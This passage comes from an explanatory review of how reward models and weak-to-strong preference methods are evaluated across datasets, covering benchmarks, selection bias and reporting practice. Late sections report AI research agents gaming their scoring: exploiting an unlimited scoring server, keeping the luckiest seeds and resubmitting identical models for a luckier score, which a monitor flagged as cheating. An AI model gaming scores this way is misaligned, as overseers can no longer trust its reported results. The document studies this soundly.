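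The difference comes largely from the training inputs. The weak-to-strong student generates its own training inputs, and nearly all of them concern the task being taught, so the other neurons hardly respond. The ordinary student trains on inputs of every kind. In the preference experiments, students and source-gold models both learn from answers in an existing dataset, so this protection doesn't apply.

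The theorem also covers only the features, not the final reward. Awano and Suzuki note that if the final layer were then trained on the teacher's labels, it would stop using the preserved features, because the labels contain no information about the other tasks. Still, their result is a good reason not to assume that weak supervision must do more damage than the alternative.

### Could internal measurements warn of poor transfer?

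A developer who has answers from a new dataset but no labels can still measure how far a student has drifted on those answers. The results above suggest that drift wouldn't be a reliable warning of poor performance. The Llama student with the strongest anchoring drifted least, yet it did worse on Anthropic Helpful than the one with the weakest anchoring. Among the Qwen students, the one with no anchoring did best.

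The probe's score on source data is no better a guide. The naive student scored slightly higher than the confidence-based one on HelpSteer3 (71.07% against 70.19%), but on Anthropic Helpful the confidence-based student's representations did better by almost four points.

A more promising approach compares the teacher with the strong model before any weak-to-strong training. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, start from the idea that a teacher's errors do harm only if the student can learn them. Their score is

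$$\big\|P_s\,(I-P_w)\big\|.$$

To compute it, a researcher runs both models on the same unlabelled inputs and keeps the main directions in which each model's representations vary. $P_w$ describes the label patterns that the weak model can fit using those directions, and $P_s$ does the same for the strong model. $I-P_w$ describes what the weak model can't fit, so the whole expression measures how much the strong model can fit that the weak model can't. A high score is a bad sign because the weak model makes its errors on those patterns, and the strong model can copy them.

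In one example, the strong model's main feature is the correct answer, and the weak model's is a mixture of the correct answer and random noise. The weak model has an average squared error of 0.4. The strong model fits the weak model's training labels almost perfectly, including the noise, but its error on new examples is only 0.16. Its main feature can't represent the noise, so it memorises the noise in minor features that have almost no effect on its predictions for new data.

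Xue and colleagues tested the score in three settings, each with one strong model and many weak ones:

| Task | Weak models | What the student trains |
|---|---|---|
| Three datasets on physical properties of molecules | 150 small transformers | Final layer |
| Two datasets of moral judgements | 22 text-embedding models | Final layer |
| Science questions, product reviews and reading comprehension | 28 language models | Whole model |

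In all three, the score correlated strongly with the student's error. It remained useful among smaller language models, where the size of the teacher was a poor guide. The researcher has to choose how many directions to keep and how strongly to regularise, and cannot check those choices directly without labels.

Nobody has yet shown that the score works under preference shift. None of the eight datasets contains preference comparisons, and the training and test examples always came from the same distribution. The score is also a tool for choosing a teacher for a given student and dataset, whereas a developer worried about transfer has already trained the student and wants to know how it will perform on other data.

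No measurement made without labels can fully answer that question. If two groups of annotators label the same prompts and answers under opposite policies, every measurement of the student's hidden states will be identical for both groups. Such measurements might show that the prompts or answers are unfamiliar, but at least some of the annotators' labels are needed to tell whether they want something different.

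## Can a model pass a cross-dataset test and still have learned the wrong rule?

A model can score well on an unseen dataset and still have learned the wrong rule, because the mistake shows up only on pairs where the right rule and the wrong one choose differently. Ordinary datasets may contain few such pairs, even when they cover unrelated subjects. Some researchers therefore build test sets made up mostly of these pairs, and models that transfer well between ordinary datasets often do badly on them.

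### How many pairs can tell two rules apart?

Suppose annotators always prefer the correct answer in two datasets, one about cooking and one about bicycle repair. The correct answer is also the longer one in 90% of the cooking pairs and 85% of the bicycle repair pairs. A model that has learned only to pick the longer answer scores 90% on cooking and 85% on bicycle repair, which looks like good transfer.

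Another model judges correctness imperfectly, getting 86% of pairs right regardless of subject or length. It scores lower than the length model on cooking and one point higher on bicycles. With 1,000 test pairs, that one-point difference has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so it could easily be chance. A hundred bicycle pairs in which the shorter answer is always correct would distinguish the two models, because this model would score about 86% and the length model, which always picks the longer answer, would score zero.

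More generally, let $d$ be the share of test pairs on which two rules choose different answers, and $q$ the share of those pairs on which the right rule matches the label. The right rule's lead in accuracy is

$$d\,q-d\,(1-q)=d\,(2q-1).$$

On the bicycle data, $d=0.15$ and $q=1$, so a perfect judge of correctness would score 15 points higher than the length rule. If a fifth of the labels were wrong on the pairs where the two disagree, the gap would shrink to nine points. A new subject or a new set of annotators makes the test more revealing only if it raises $d$ or $q$. The natural differences among preference datasets may not raise either. For example, the annotators of all three helpfulness datasets tended to prefer the longer answer.

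### From Python to US history

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, using 69 shifts from a source dataset to a target dataset. Each example has an instruction and two answers, and the reward model must give the higher score to the answer that follows the instruction. The models learned from gold labels, without a weak teacher. The largest was Meta's LLaMA-30B.

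Many of the shifts between the tuning and test data were simply large. After tuning on Python programming tasks, LLaMA-30B chose correctly on 84% of US history questions (a caption elsewhere in the paper gives 90%). Tuning on easy pattern puzzles carried over to much harder ones. Results like these suggest that the model had learned a general rule to prefer whichever answer follows the instruction.

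The researchers also built examples in which that rule conflicts with other plausible ones. In a simplified version, the prompt asks for the name of an animal that barks, written without capital letters, but mentions a $100 reward for using them. Reward models tuned on standard instructions often preferred the disobedient answer. They also favoured accurate answers when the instruction asked for inaccurate ones, and they repeated common misconceptions.

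Clymer and colleagues conclude that the models favour answers resembling the internet text they were pretrained on. To check this, they used the untuned LLaMA-30B as a judge, treating the answer with the higher probability, averaged over its tokens, as the preferred one. Across the 69 shifts, the tuned model tended to do well where the untuned one did (correlation 0.7). The tuned model agreed with the untuned one on 70% of target pairs and with the correct labels on only 66%.

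It is less clear what the models learned. If tuning had taught them to pick probable text, the effect should be strongest after training on data where the probable answer is usually correct. The researchers found only a weak relation (0.2). They suggest instead that tuning more easily picks up features that are common in pretraining data, such as a helpful tone, but they consider their evidence for this weak.

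In one of the shifts, a real version of the length example, the preferred answer is always the shorter one in the source dataset and the longer one in the target. The published scores imply that the tuned model got nearly every target pair wrong. It kept using length even when a tenth of its training examples came from the target dataset and contradicted the rule.

Larger models did better when the test data simply differed a lot from the training data, but on average they did no better when the test data was designed to expose a wrong rule. A researcher who ran only the first kind of test would have seen steady progress.

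### What the untuned model adds

GENIES uses two ratios to measure transfer. Let $S$ be the target accuracy of the strong model after tuning on source data, $T$ its accuracy after tuning on the target's own examples, and $Z$ its accuracy before any tuning. Then

$$\text{elicitation}=\frac{S}{T},\qquad \text{differential elicitation}=\frac{S-Z}{T}.$$

Elicitation estimates the share of what the model could get right that it actually gets right. Differential elicitation counts only what the tuning added. $T$ has the same role as the target-gold model, except that the researchers removed giveaways from some target datasets before tuning on them. The ratios in this table are calculated from their published accuracies for LLaMA-30B.

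| Tuned on | Tested on | $Z$ (%) | $S$ (%) | $T$ (%) | Elicitation | Differential elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Science questions that request a wrong answer | 18.4 | 42.4 | 95.2 | 45% | 25% |
| Python | Common misconceptions | 40.7 | 58.8 | 93.9 | 63% | 19% |
| Mathematics | Personality traits | 87.2 | 65.0 | 100.0 | 65% | −22% |
| Pattern puzzles | Questions that tempt people into a logical slip | 36.8 | 13.2 | 100.0 | 13% | −24% |
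| Pattern puzzles | Sycophancy | 51.6 | 94.4 | 96.8 | 98% | 44% |

The second and third rows have nearly the same elicitation, but tuning on Python raised accuracy by 18 points and tuning on mathematics lowered it by 22, a difference that appears only in $Z$.

Neither PGR nor AOG includes $Z$, the untuned strong model's score. Both compare the student with the teacher, and PGR adds the source-gold model, but all three models have had preference training. Suppose that on a target dataset the teacher scores 60%, the student 66%, the source-gold model 68% and the target-gold model 80%. AOG is +6 points and PGR is 75%. If the untuned strong model scored 70%, though, the student beat its teacher only because it started from a better model. Training on the weak labels lowered its score by 4 points, and differential elicitation is −5%.

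The usual explanation for weak-to-strong learning is that weak labels bring out abilities the strong model already has. Testing that explanation requires measuring how well the strong model performs before it is trained on those labels. Le and colleagues compared their students with teachers and with gold-trained models, but not with the untuned strong model.

When $Z$ is far below 50%, differential elicitation can give a positive score to a model that does worse than guessing. In the first row of the table, such a model scores 25%, while guessing would score 33%. On the shift from short to long answers, the best method scored 63% and guessing scored 52%. Readers need $S$ as well as the ratio to see that such a method is barely better than guessing.

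$Z$ also depends on how the researcher measures it. A reward model's scoring layer starts with random weights, so the untuned model has no scores to compare and the researcher has to find another way to use it as a judge. *RMGAP* includes four ways of getting judgements from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model with no special reward training:

- From the probability that it answers "yes" when asked whether an answer is good, its pairwise accuracy was 66.8%.
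- From the probability of the answer's own text, it was 61.3%.
- When the model ranked four answers at once, it was 58.2%.
- When it graded each answer out of ten, it was 43.8%, probably because tied grades count as errors.

The same model's baseline could therefore move by 23 points.

A low $Z$ doesn't show that the model lacks the relevant knowledge, either. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, asked pretrained Llama models to judge mathematical solutions, factual claims and pairs of chat answers. Even with a carefully optimised prompt, accuracy was often no better than guessing. The researchers then had each model search for labels that were logically consistent and easy to predict from one another. Training on these labels worked as well as training on gold labels for mathematics and factual claims.

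### Confidence on unfamiliar pairs

GENIES also measures calibration, which is how closely a model's stated probabilities match the share of pairs it gets right. The researchers sort predictions into five equal ranges of probability and compute

$$\text{calibration error}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\big(\text{mean confidence}_i-\text{accuracy}_i\big)^2}.$$

Suppose the mean confidences in the five ranges are 55%, 65%, 75%, 85% and 95%, and the accuracies are 52%, 55%, 60%, 65% and 70%. The gaps are 3, 10, 15, 20 and 25 points, and the calibration error is about 0.165. Each range counts equally, so a range with ten pairs affects the result as much as one with a thousand.

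On the 15 hard shifts that make up the final benchmark, ordinary fine-tuning had a calibration error of 0.37, compared with 0.30 for the most accurate alternative. That alternative leaves the model's weights unchanged and scores answers using a direction in the model's activations that separates good answers from bad. Fine-tuning was more accurate on matched tests (94% against 86%), but its average differential elicitation on the hard shifts was only 4%, compared with 12% for the alternative and a maximum of about 48%.

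Calibration can't replace accuracy. Random guessing had a calibration error of 0.01, because a model that always gives 50% and is right half the time is almost perfectly calibrated. Calibration is useful alongside accuracy because a developer gets no warning when a reward model is wrong at 95% confidence.

### Prominent features, unbalanced data and impossible questions

Wen and colleagues designed one test to be impossible for their method. The preferred poem in each pair was the one that mentioned the sun, but the instructions asked only which poem was better. The method did no better than guessing. It can find only rules that the pretrained model already connects with the task.

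Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) designed a set of tests for this problem in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They argue that standard benchmarks make methods that work without labels for the task itself look better than they are. These benchmarks have three properties that real tasks may lack: truth is usually the most prominent feature, the training data have about as many true examples as false ones, and every question has an answer.

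They tested prompting methods and linear probes on Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Some methods used no labels, some used labels only from a much easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers, and others combined the two approaches. They also tried ensembles, which pool the predictions of many probes.

In one experiment, researchers gave models a feature to follow that was more prominent than truth. Each example paired a correct solution to a school mathematics problem with an incorrect one, and the researchers added a remark that a professor agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. A model that followed the professor would be right only half the time. The remark lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten points. Adding extra punctuation to a randomly chosen solution usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and changing the tense usually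 lowered it by less than two.

Another test used comments by politicians, with separate labels for factual correctness and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked about factual correctness, almost every method gave answers that matched the political leaning labels better than the correctness labels. The exceptions were the ensembles built from the main directions of variation in the model's activations.

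In a test with unbalanced training data, methods had to tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones. They were scored on the chance of ranking a random malicious sequence as more suspicious than a random safe one, so guessing gives 0.5. When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, only the probe trained on number comparisons, which never saw those sequences, exceeded 0.75. It scored 0.87 with the larger model and 0.67 with the smaller one.

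Imbalanced training data didn't always hurt performance. On mathematics solutions, two of the label-free probes did as well or better when every training solution was wrong, but clearly worse when every one was right. The researchers had expected both extremes to hurt performance.

The last test, "impossible questions", mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions that have no correct label. A good method should give the solutions extreme scores and the opinions middling ones. The researchers measured what share of the variance in the combined scores came from variation among the mathematics scores. A method that treats both kinds alike gets 50%. Every method without labels for the task stayed below 60%, although some ranked mathematics solutions well. If the two sets of scores had the same average, a variance of 4 for mathematics and 3 for opinions would give 57%.

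Ensembles and combined methods sometimes helped, but none was reliable across the tests. Canavan and colleagues did not test weak-to-strong methods, so their results don't show how a student trained on a teacher's preference labels would do. A similar concern applies, because a weak teacher's labels may also fit a prominent feature better than the truth.

### What an average can hide

Liu and colleagues did study weak-to-strong learning, though with images. These are the numbers of pictures in the unbalanced training set of Waterbirds, their dataset of birds on land and water:

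| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Water bird | 1,057 | 56 |
| Land bird | 184 | 3,498 |

A classifier that uses only the background gets 4,555 of these 4,795 pictures right, or 95%. It would do equally well on a second collection with the same proportions, even if the species and locations were different. It scores 50% on a balanced test set and zero on water birds over land.

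Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any group. Average accuracy can hide a model's reliance on the background, even on balanced data. A model that gets 90% of the typical pictures and 60% of the untypical ones right depends much more on the background than a model that gets 75% of both right, but their averages are the same.

The effect of group proportions on the student's gain, described earlier, was fairly consistent across four datasets and ten pairs of models. When the teacher had learned from balanced data, having more untypical examples in the student's data raised the student's gain in average accuracy in 36 of 40 cases and its gain in worst-group accuracy in 29 of 30. When the teacher had learned from unbalanced data, balancing the student's data lowered the gain in average accuracy in 32 of 40 cases and the gain in worst-group accuracy in 22 of 30.

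Average accuracy can also understate how much a remedy helps. With an unbalanced teacher and balanced student data on Waterbirds, retraining the student on its most confident examples improved average accuracy by 8% and worst-group accuracy by 32% relative to ordinary weak-to-strong training.

The same measure works for preference data, sometimes without new labels. A researcher could divide Anthropic Helpful's 2,332 test pairs by whether annotators preferred the longer answer. If the test set resembles the rest of the data, annotators would have preferred the shorter answer in about 950 pairs, enough to measure accuracy on them to within about three percentage points. A model that always picks the longer answer would score zero on those pairs and 100% on the rest.

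A weak-to-strong student may also have learned the wrong rule by copying its teacher. For example, if the teacher gets 74% of pairs right, two students could each get 76% in different ways. One might be right on 95% of the pairs the teacher got right and 22% of those the teacher got wrong, while the other is right on 85% and 50%. Both improve on the teacher by the same amount, but the first mostly repeats the teacher's errors. Noise in the gold labels would keep even a perfect judge below 100% on the pairs the teacher got wrong, so comparing the students' accuracy on those pairs is more useful than looking at either student's accuracy alone.

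Worst-group accuracy can't reveal a shortcut that nobody has thought of, because someone has to define the groups. It also understates performance when the groups are small. If a model's true accuracy is 80% in each of four groups of 100 pairs, the lowest measured accuracy will average about 76% by chance.

### When the right answer depends on the prompt

A model can't succeed on *RMGAP* by learning one general idea of a good answer, because each answer in a set of four has its own prompt. The benchmark has 1,097 such sets, with two paraphrases of every prompt.

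With this design, a reward model can't pass by ignoring the prompt. Suppose it always gives its highest score to the longest answer, or to the most polished one. It will pick the same answer for all four prompts and be right for one, for a best-of-four accuracy of 25%. Its pairwise accuracy will be exactly 50%, because every pair of answers appears under two prompts with opposite correct choices. On an ordinary preference dataset, either rule could score well above chance.

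Of 24 reward models, Qwen3-235B had the highest best-of-four accuracy, at 49.27%. It is a large language model that was given all four answers at once and told to rank them. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model trained as a reward model, reached 49.16%. These models make some use of the prompt but still pick the wrong answer about half the time.

The two leaders differ much more in consistency, which is how often all three wordings of a prompt produce the same ranking of the four answers. The trained reward model's rankings matched 58% of the time, and Qwen3-235B's only 16%. Some of the inconsistency may come from answer order rather than wording, because the procedure also shuffles the answers before each ranking.

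The best achievable score may be below 100%, so 49% may be more than half of it. Language models wrote the prompts and answers and did most of the checking, while people inspected a random fifth of the data. Some prompts may suit two answers almost equally well, and even a careful human judge would then score below 100%. The benchmark also varies only style, so it doesn't test whether a reward model can follow a prompt that changes what counts as safe or correct.

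### Are constructed tests fair?

Results on constructed tests may be weak evidence about ordinary use. Few users offer a chatbot $100 to ignore an instruction, as a test prompt might. The GENIES benchmark includes its 15 shifts partly because models did badly on them, so their average can't be used to estimate how often reward models fail in general. Canavan and colleagues admit that some of their datasets are unrealistic. When they mixed mathematics with political opinions, for example, some methods learned to tell the two sources apart.

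This is a good objection to using such scores as forecasts, but a weaker one to using them to test for a particular failure. If a reward model ranks nearly every pair wrongly once the shorter answer becomes the worse one, it was relying on length, however rare such pairs are in practice. To estimate how much accuracy this loses, a developer can label a few hundred pairs from the intended use and count how often the shorter answer is worse. If that happens in 2% of pairs, a model that chooses by length is at most two percentage points less accurate than one that always chooses the better answer.

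That calculation assumes that someone else chose the answers. Training a policy favours answers the reward model overrates, so pairs that were rare in the test data can become common. Clymer and colleagues make the related point that a reward model used for training has to generalise well in the worst case, not only on average.

Passing a cross-dataset test proves much less than failing one. A model that does well when length and quality conflict isn't relying on length alone, but it could still be following tone or formatting, or copying its teacher. Canavan and colleagues also warn that real tasks may contain problems nobody thought to include in their own tests, and that without correct labels those failures could go unnoticed.

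## What happens when methods are chosen by their benchmark score?

A researcher who compares many methods on a benchmark and keeps the best one will usually overestimate how well it works. Chance raises some scores and lowers others, and the top score is more likely to be one that chance raised. Adding data from new sources to the benchmark doesn't prevent this. The chosen method may also suit the benchmark's datasets and do worse on others.

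### Ten equal methods

Suppose ten training methods all produce students with a true accuracy of 76% on data like HelpSteer3's, and a researcher tests one student from each on the same 915 pairs. If any two students disagree on a fifth of the pairs, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Each score then has noise specific to it, with a standard deviation of about $1.5/\sqrt{2}\approx1.05$ points.

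The table shows how far, on average, the best score exceeds 76%. The last column converts this excess to PGR, the share of the gap between the teacher and the source-gold model that a student recovers. The conversion uses the Llama gap of 5.31 points on HelpSteer3.

| Equal methods compared | Average excess of the best score (points) | Excess in PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.6 | 11% |
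| 10 | 1.6 | 30% |
| 100 | 2.6 | 49% |

With ten methods, luck adds almost as much to the winner's score as the naive Llama student gained over its teacher on HelpSteer3 (1.71 points). If the researcher tested the winner on 915 new pairs, its expected score would be 76% again.

If the researcher adds 915 pairs from a different dataset and ranks the methods by their average score on both datasets, the excess for ten methods falls to about 1.1 points. It falls only because there are twice as many pairs, so another 915 pairs from HelpSteer3 would have reduced it just as much.

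Random seeds add more noise. In *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, Zaveri (2026) retrained image classifiers several times with identical settings. On one dataset, accuracy on an unseen domain typically had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across seeds. Reporting the best of five seeds would raise the reported accuracy by about 2.6 points on average. The best model may be more accurate than the other four on that domain, but others who use the method shouldn't expect the same score.

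Real methods do differ, so choosing by score also finds better ones. We can treat a score as the sum of the method's general quality, its fit to the benchmark's particular datasets, and luck. If these are independent and roughly normal, with variances $\sigma_g^2$, $\sigma_d^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, the share of the winner's lead over the average method that we should expect on unrelated data is

$$\frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sigma_g^2+\sigma_d^2+\sigma_e^2}.$$

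If the three variances are equal, a third of the lead carries over. A very large test set would remove the luck and raise the share to half. To raise it further, the researcher has to choose methods by their scores on a wider range of datasets.

### 800 hours of automated search

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic project published in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran a long search for weak-to-strong learning methods. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel, proposing methods, running experiments and sharing their results and code. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base.

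The training pairs came from HelpSteer3 and its predecessor, HelpSteer2. The test set combined held-out pairs from those two datasets with shifted pairs from two reward-model benchmarks, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods by hand, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, using a total of 800 agent-hours that cost about $18,000.

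The agents had no labels. They sent predictions to a server, which returned a PGR, and they could do this as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test set "essentially" a validation set, one that happened to include shifted data. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the one with the best score, and used it to train the next generation. (Agents also gamed the scoring in other ways, and the researchers disqualified the entries they caught.)

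Limiting submissions didn't help much unless the limit was as tight as about ten in hundreds of hours. Under looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions more carefully.

Luck is unlikely to explain most of the rise in PGR from 0.23 to 0.97. The researchers had picked two models with a substantial performance gap, so a point or two of noise could not move PGR that far. But 0.97 is the best score from a long search on the same test set, and we can't infer from it how much of the gap the method would recover on other data.

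### Moving a model and moving a method

In the cross-dataset tests by Le and colleagues, a trained student keeps its weights and judges pairs from a new dataset, so the tests measure whether the *model* transfers. A *method* transfers if researchers can use the same recipe to train a new teacher and student on new data and get a similar gain.

A recipe can work on new training datasets without producing models that generalize beyond them. For example, a recipe that helps students learn a dataset's quirks could work on every dataset where researchers retrain it, while each resulting model fails on all the others. The reverse is also possible, since a recipe tuned to HelpSteer3 might produce one student that judges many kinds of answers well but be useless on other training data.

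The RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 pairs tested whether models transferred. To test whether the methods did, Wen and colleagues used two methods that the agents had found on chat data to retrain students on mathematics and code, where the student judges whether a solution is correct. They allowed new hyperparameters but no changes to the methods.

For the best chat method, Anthropic reports a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, where the best human-tuned result was about half as high. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's ability to judge before any training, and the strong model was much worse at judging code.

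These results are better evidence for the methods than the chat score is, because the search that produced the methods used only chat data. Still, two methods and two new tasks are a small sample. If the researchers tuned the hyperparameters on the same scores they reported, those PGRs are somewhat too high as well.

The researchers also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. The method, which had a PGR of 0.78 on the original chat data, corrects the teacher's labels before the student learns from them:

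1. Ask the untrained strong model which answer is better, using several wordings and both orders, and record how strongly it prefers one.
2. Estimate how often the teacher is wrong on pairs of different kinds, based on the teacher's confidence and on how firmly and consistently the strong model agrees with it.
3. Combine the strong model's view with the teacher's label by Bayes' rule to get a new probability for each pair.
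4. Train the student on the new probabilities, use its predictions to re-estimate the teacher's errors, and repeat.

Suppose the strong model gives answer A a 70% chance of being better, but the teacher prefers B. If the teacher is right on 60% of similar pairs, the new probability for A is

$$\frac{0.7\times0.4}{0.7\times0.4+0.3\times0.6}\approx0.61,$$

so the correction overrules the teacher. If the teacher is right on 90% of such pairs, the probability for A falls to 0.21 and the teacher prevails. If the strong model has no preference at all, its 50% changes nothing, and the new label still favours whichever answer the teacher chose.

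That last case is close to what happened with Sonnet 4. Its untrained preferences on the production data were too faint to correct many labels. The best configuration improved accuracy on held-out data by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Even that figure probably overstates the real gain, because it comes from the best of several configurations.

Wen and colleagues suspect that they drew out Sonnet's preferences badly, because they asked it only for a one-letter choice. They also didn't test the method that reached 0.97. Anthropic's news post calls the tested method the agents' most effective, but the technical report calls it one of the top performers. The trial therefore shows that one good method failed to carry over to one production setting, but not whether the best one would have.

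### Shortcuts that survive a shifted test

The researchers ran the main search on chat data because the agents had found ways to solve the mathematics and coding tasks without using the teacher or the strong model's abilities. In mathematics, the most common answer to a problem was usually correct. In coding, an agent could group the solutions by the model that wrote them, and some groups contained more correct solutions than others.

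Both tasks had test sets that differed from the training data. The mathematics test used problems from the AIME, a well-known competition, and the coding test used harder problems. Wen and colleagues report that high-scoring methods built on such patterns also passed these tests. The shortcuts probably still worked because the researchers had assembled the solutions to the new problems in the same way.

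A long search makes such failures more likely because it can find unexpected shortcuts, and none of the researchers had predicted these. The researchers recommend searching on several domains and datasets at once, then testing the highest-scoring methods on entirely new datasets.

### What the follow-up study changed

In August 2026, a second Anthropic project put much of that advice into practice. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents the different problem of training small open models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and compliance with jailbreaks. The study can't show whether the earlier weak-to-strong methods hold up, but it changed the scoring in several ways that would also suit preference learning.

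The agents had to improve three to five benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, the researchers measured the share $c_i$ of the distance to a perfect score that a method closed, then took the geometric mean:

$$\text{score}=\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n}c_i\Big)^{1/n}.$$

A method that closes 60%, 60% and 0% of the distance on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 40% but a geometric mean of zero, so under the geometric mean, success on two benchmarks can't make up for failure on the third. Agents submitted trained models instead of predictions and never saw the test examples. A further benchmark was kept entirely in files they had no permission to read.

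For further tests, the researchers then chose the leading method that scored highest on the hidden benchmark. They point out that this made the hidden benchmark a validation set for that choice. For the final test they used Petri, an automated auditor that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, because they had not used its scores to select anything.

The top method from the search beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmarks for all ten behaviours. The methods picked for further testing also beat the untrained models in almost every Petri audit. But Chen and colleagues warn that the agents' score on the original benchmarks is too high, because it is the best of roughly 150 scored methods.

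Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when agents optimise only one benchmark. On prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing, the winning method closed 70.9% of the distance on the benchmark used to choose it. On two benchmarks not used in the search, it widened the distance by 11.9% on one and closed 2.0% of it on the other. In a larger experiment with jailbreaks, three teams of agents each optimised a different benchmark and made progress on it. When the researchers tested each team's winning method on the measures that team had not optimised, the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

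Even with several benchmarks, a higher score did not always mean a safer model. For two of the ten behaviours, the researchers audited methods with different leaderboard ranks. Lower audit scores are better.

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the median | 5.4 | 2.5 |
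| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Almost all of the improvement came from moving from the bottom to the middle of the leaderboard. For deception, the top-ranked method was no better than the median one. We would expect this if luck and fit to the benchmarks mostly determined the order among the top methods, but Chen and colleagues say that four methods per behaviour are too few to tell whether the benefit of choosing a higher-ranked method levels off.

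The search also did some damage where the checks were least sensitive. A method failed if it clearly reduced the model's general abilities, but the check could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points. All ten reported methods passed, even though each reduced the model's ability to follow instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

Some agents understood that luck affected scores and tried to exploit it. A monitor flagged 39 of the study's 1,601 methods for cheating. In 26 of those cases, an agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. One agent described this in its reasoning as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model", which also fairly describes the ten equal methods above.

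### Choosing settings without target labels

The same problem arises on a smaller scale whenever researchers choose hyperparameters, the settings they fix before training, such as the learning rate or the weight of ANCHOR's penalty. If they try three penalty weights and keep the one that does best on Anthropic Helpful, they have used that benchmark's labels to select the student, so its score there no longer measures transfer to new data.

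Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argue that a method meant for unseen data is incomplete unless it includes a way to choose its settings. They compare three ways. Suppose the target is Anthropic Helpful, and HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback are available for training:

- **Pooled source validation.** Train on both source datasets and choose the settings with the highest accuracy on held-out pairs from the two combined.
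- **Leave one dataset out.** Train on HelpSteer3 and test on UltraFeedback, then do the reverse. Choose the settings with the highest average accuracy, and retrain on both datasets.
- **Target validation.** Choose the settings with the highest accuracy on labelled pairs from Anthropic Helpful. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz accept this only if researchers say clearly that they did it and limit their access to the target. They allowed 20 looks per method and no early stopping.

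They also repeated the whole study three times, drawing new hyperparameters each time, so that the error bars would include luck in the search. After they tuned everything carefully, ordinary training did as well as methods designed for unseen domains. They also used larger networks and more varied training images than most earlier work, so better tuning may not be the only reason for this result.

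Leaving out a whole dataset seems closer to the real task than pooled validation, but it may not lead to better settings. Zaveri used two image benchmarks to develop a rule that combined the two approaches. It shortlisted the best 16 of 64 configurations by pooled validation, then picked the one that did best, and most consistently, with each source domain left out in turn. Zaveri fixed the rule before testing it on two new benchmarks with 14 target domains.

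The rule beat pooled validation by 0.1 points on average, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to +1.0. It did better on five target domains and worse on nine, although all 14 of its choices had scored better on the left-out source domains. A moderate benefit is still possible, and nobody has run the same test on reward models. For now, pooled source validation is the sensible default because it is simpler and takes less compute.

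Zaveri's design also guards against a less obvious use of target labels. If researchers choose every setting by source validation but try five methods and publish the one that transfers best, they have used target labels to select the method. They then need another dataset to measure how well it transfers.

Le and colleagues trained on one dataset at a time, so they could not hold one out of training. They chose ANCHOR's single penalty weight by source validation, using Llama models trained on HelpSteer3. They later checked two other settings, both with Qwen, and the same weight again did best or tied for best.

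The choice of weight seems sound, but ANCHOR's advantage over naive training was much larger in the setting used to choose it. After training on HelpSteer3, the Llama ANCHOR student beat the naive one by an average of 4.9 points on the two unseen datasets. Over the other 22 transfers, the average advantage was about 0.6 points. Tuning may not explain all of this difference, because the naive Llama student transferred unusually badly from HelpSteer3, which left more room for improvement. But 0.6 points is the better guess for a dataset or model that wasn't used to develop the method.

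In weak-to-strong learning, choosing settings with gold labels, even those from the source dataset, gives the student help it would not have if people could supply only weak labels. Researchers could instead choose settings by how often the student agrees with its teacher on held-out pairs, but this, like the training objective, rewards the student for copying its teacher's mistakes.

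## How should a transfer evaluation be run and reported?

Researchers should make every choice before they see results on the target labels, test all models on the same pairs, and publish the baselines' accuracies along with the student's. Their error bars have to match their claim, because a gain can be reliable on one test set and still be weak evidence about the next dataset. Weak-to-strong preference learning typically produces gains of one or two points, which are usually too small to confirm on current test sets.

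Official guidance is recent. NIST, the US standards agency, sought comments on a draft until March 2026 (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). Evaluation bodies from nine countries and the European Union then issued *Best Practice* (2026) through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It covers automated tests of what language models can do, not reward models, but much of its advice applies to both.

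### The procedure

1. State the claim. "This student beats its teacher on Anthropic Harmless" needs one student and one test set. "Naive training produces students that beat their teachers on new harmlessness data" needs several seeds, sources and targets. The claim should include the smallest gain that would matter.
2. Choose the sources and targets, and report all of them whatever the results. Check that no prompts appear in both. A pretrained model may also have seen a public dataset's labels, so it helps to include a small target that the researchers labelled themselves and kept private.
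3. Name what shifts between each source and target: the prompts, the answers, the labelling policy or several of these. Record any excluded pairs too. Le and colleagues removed pairs whose two answers had equal scores, so their accuracies apply only to pairs with a clear preference.
4. Fix the settings, the checkpoint, the main metric and the statistical test without using target labels. The International Network considers tuning on the final test data one of the most common and serious mistakes. It also recommends preregistration, which means agreeing on a written plan before collecting results.
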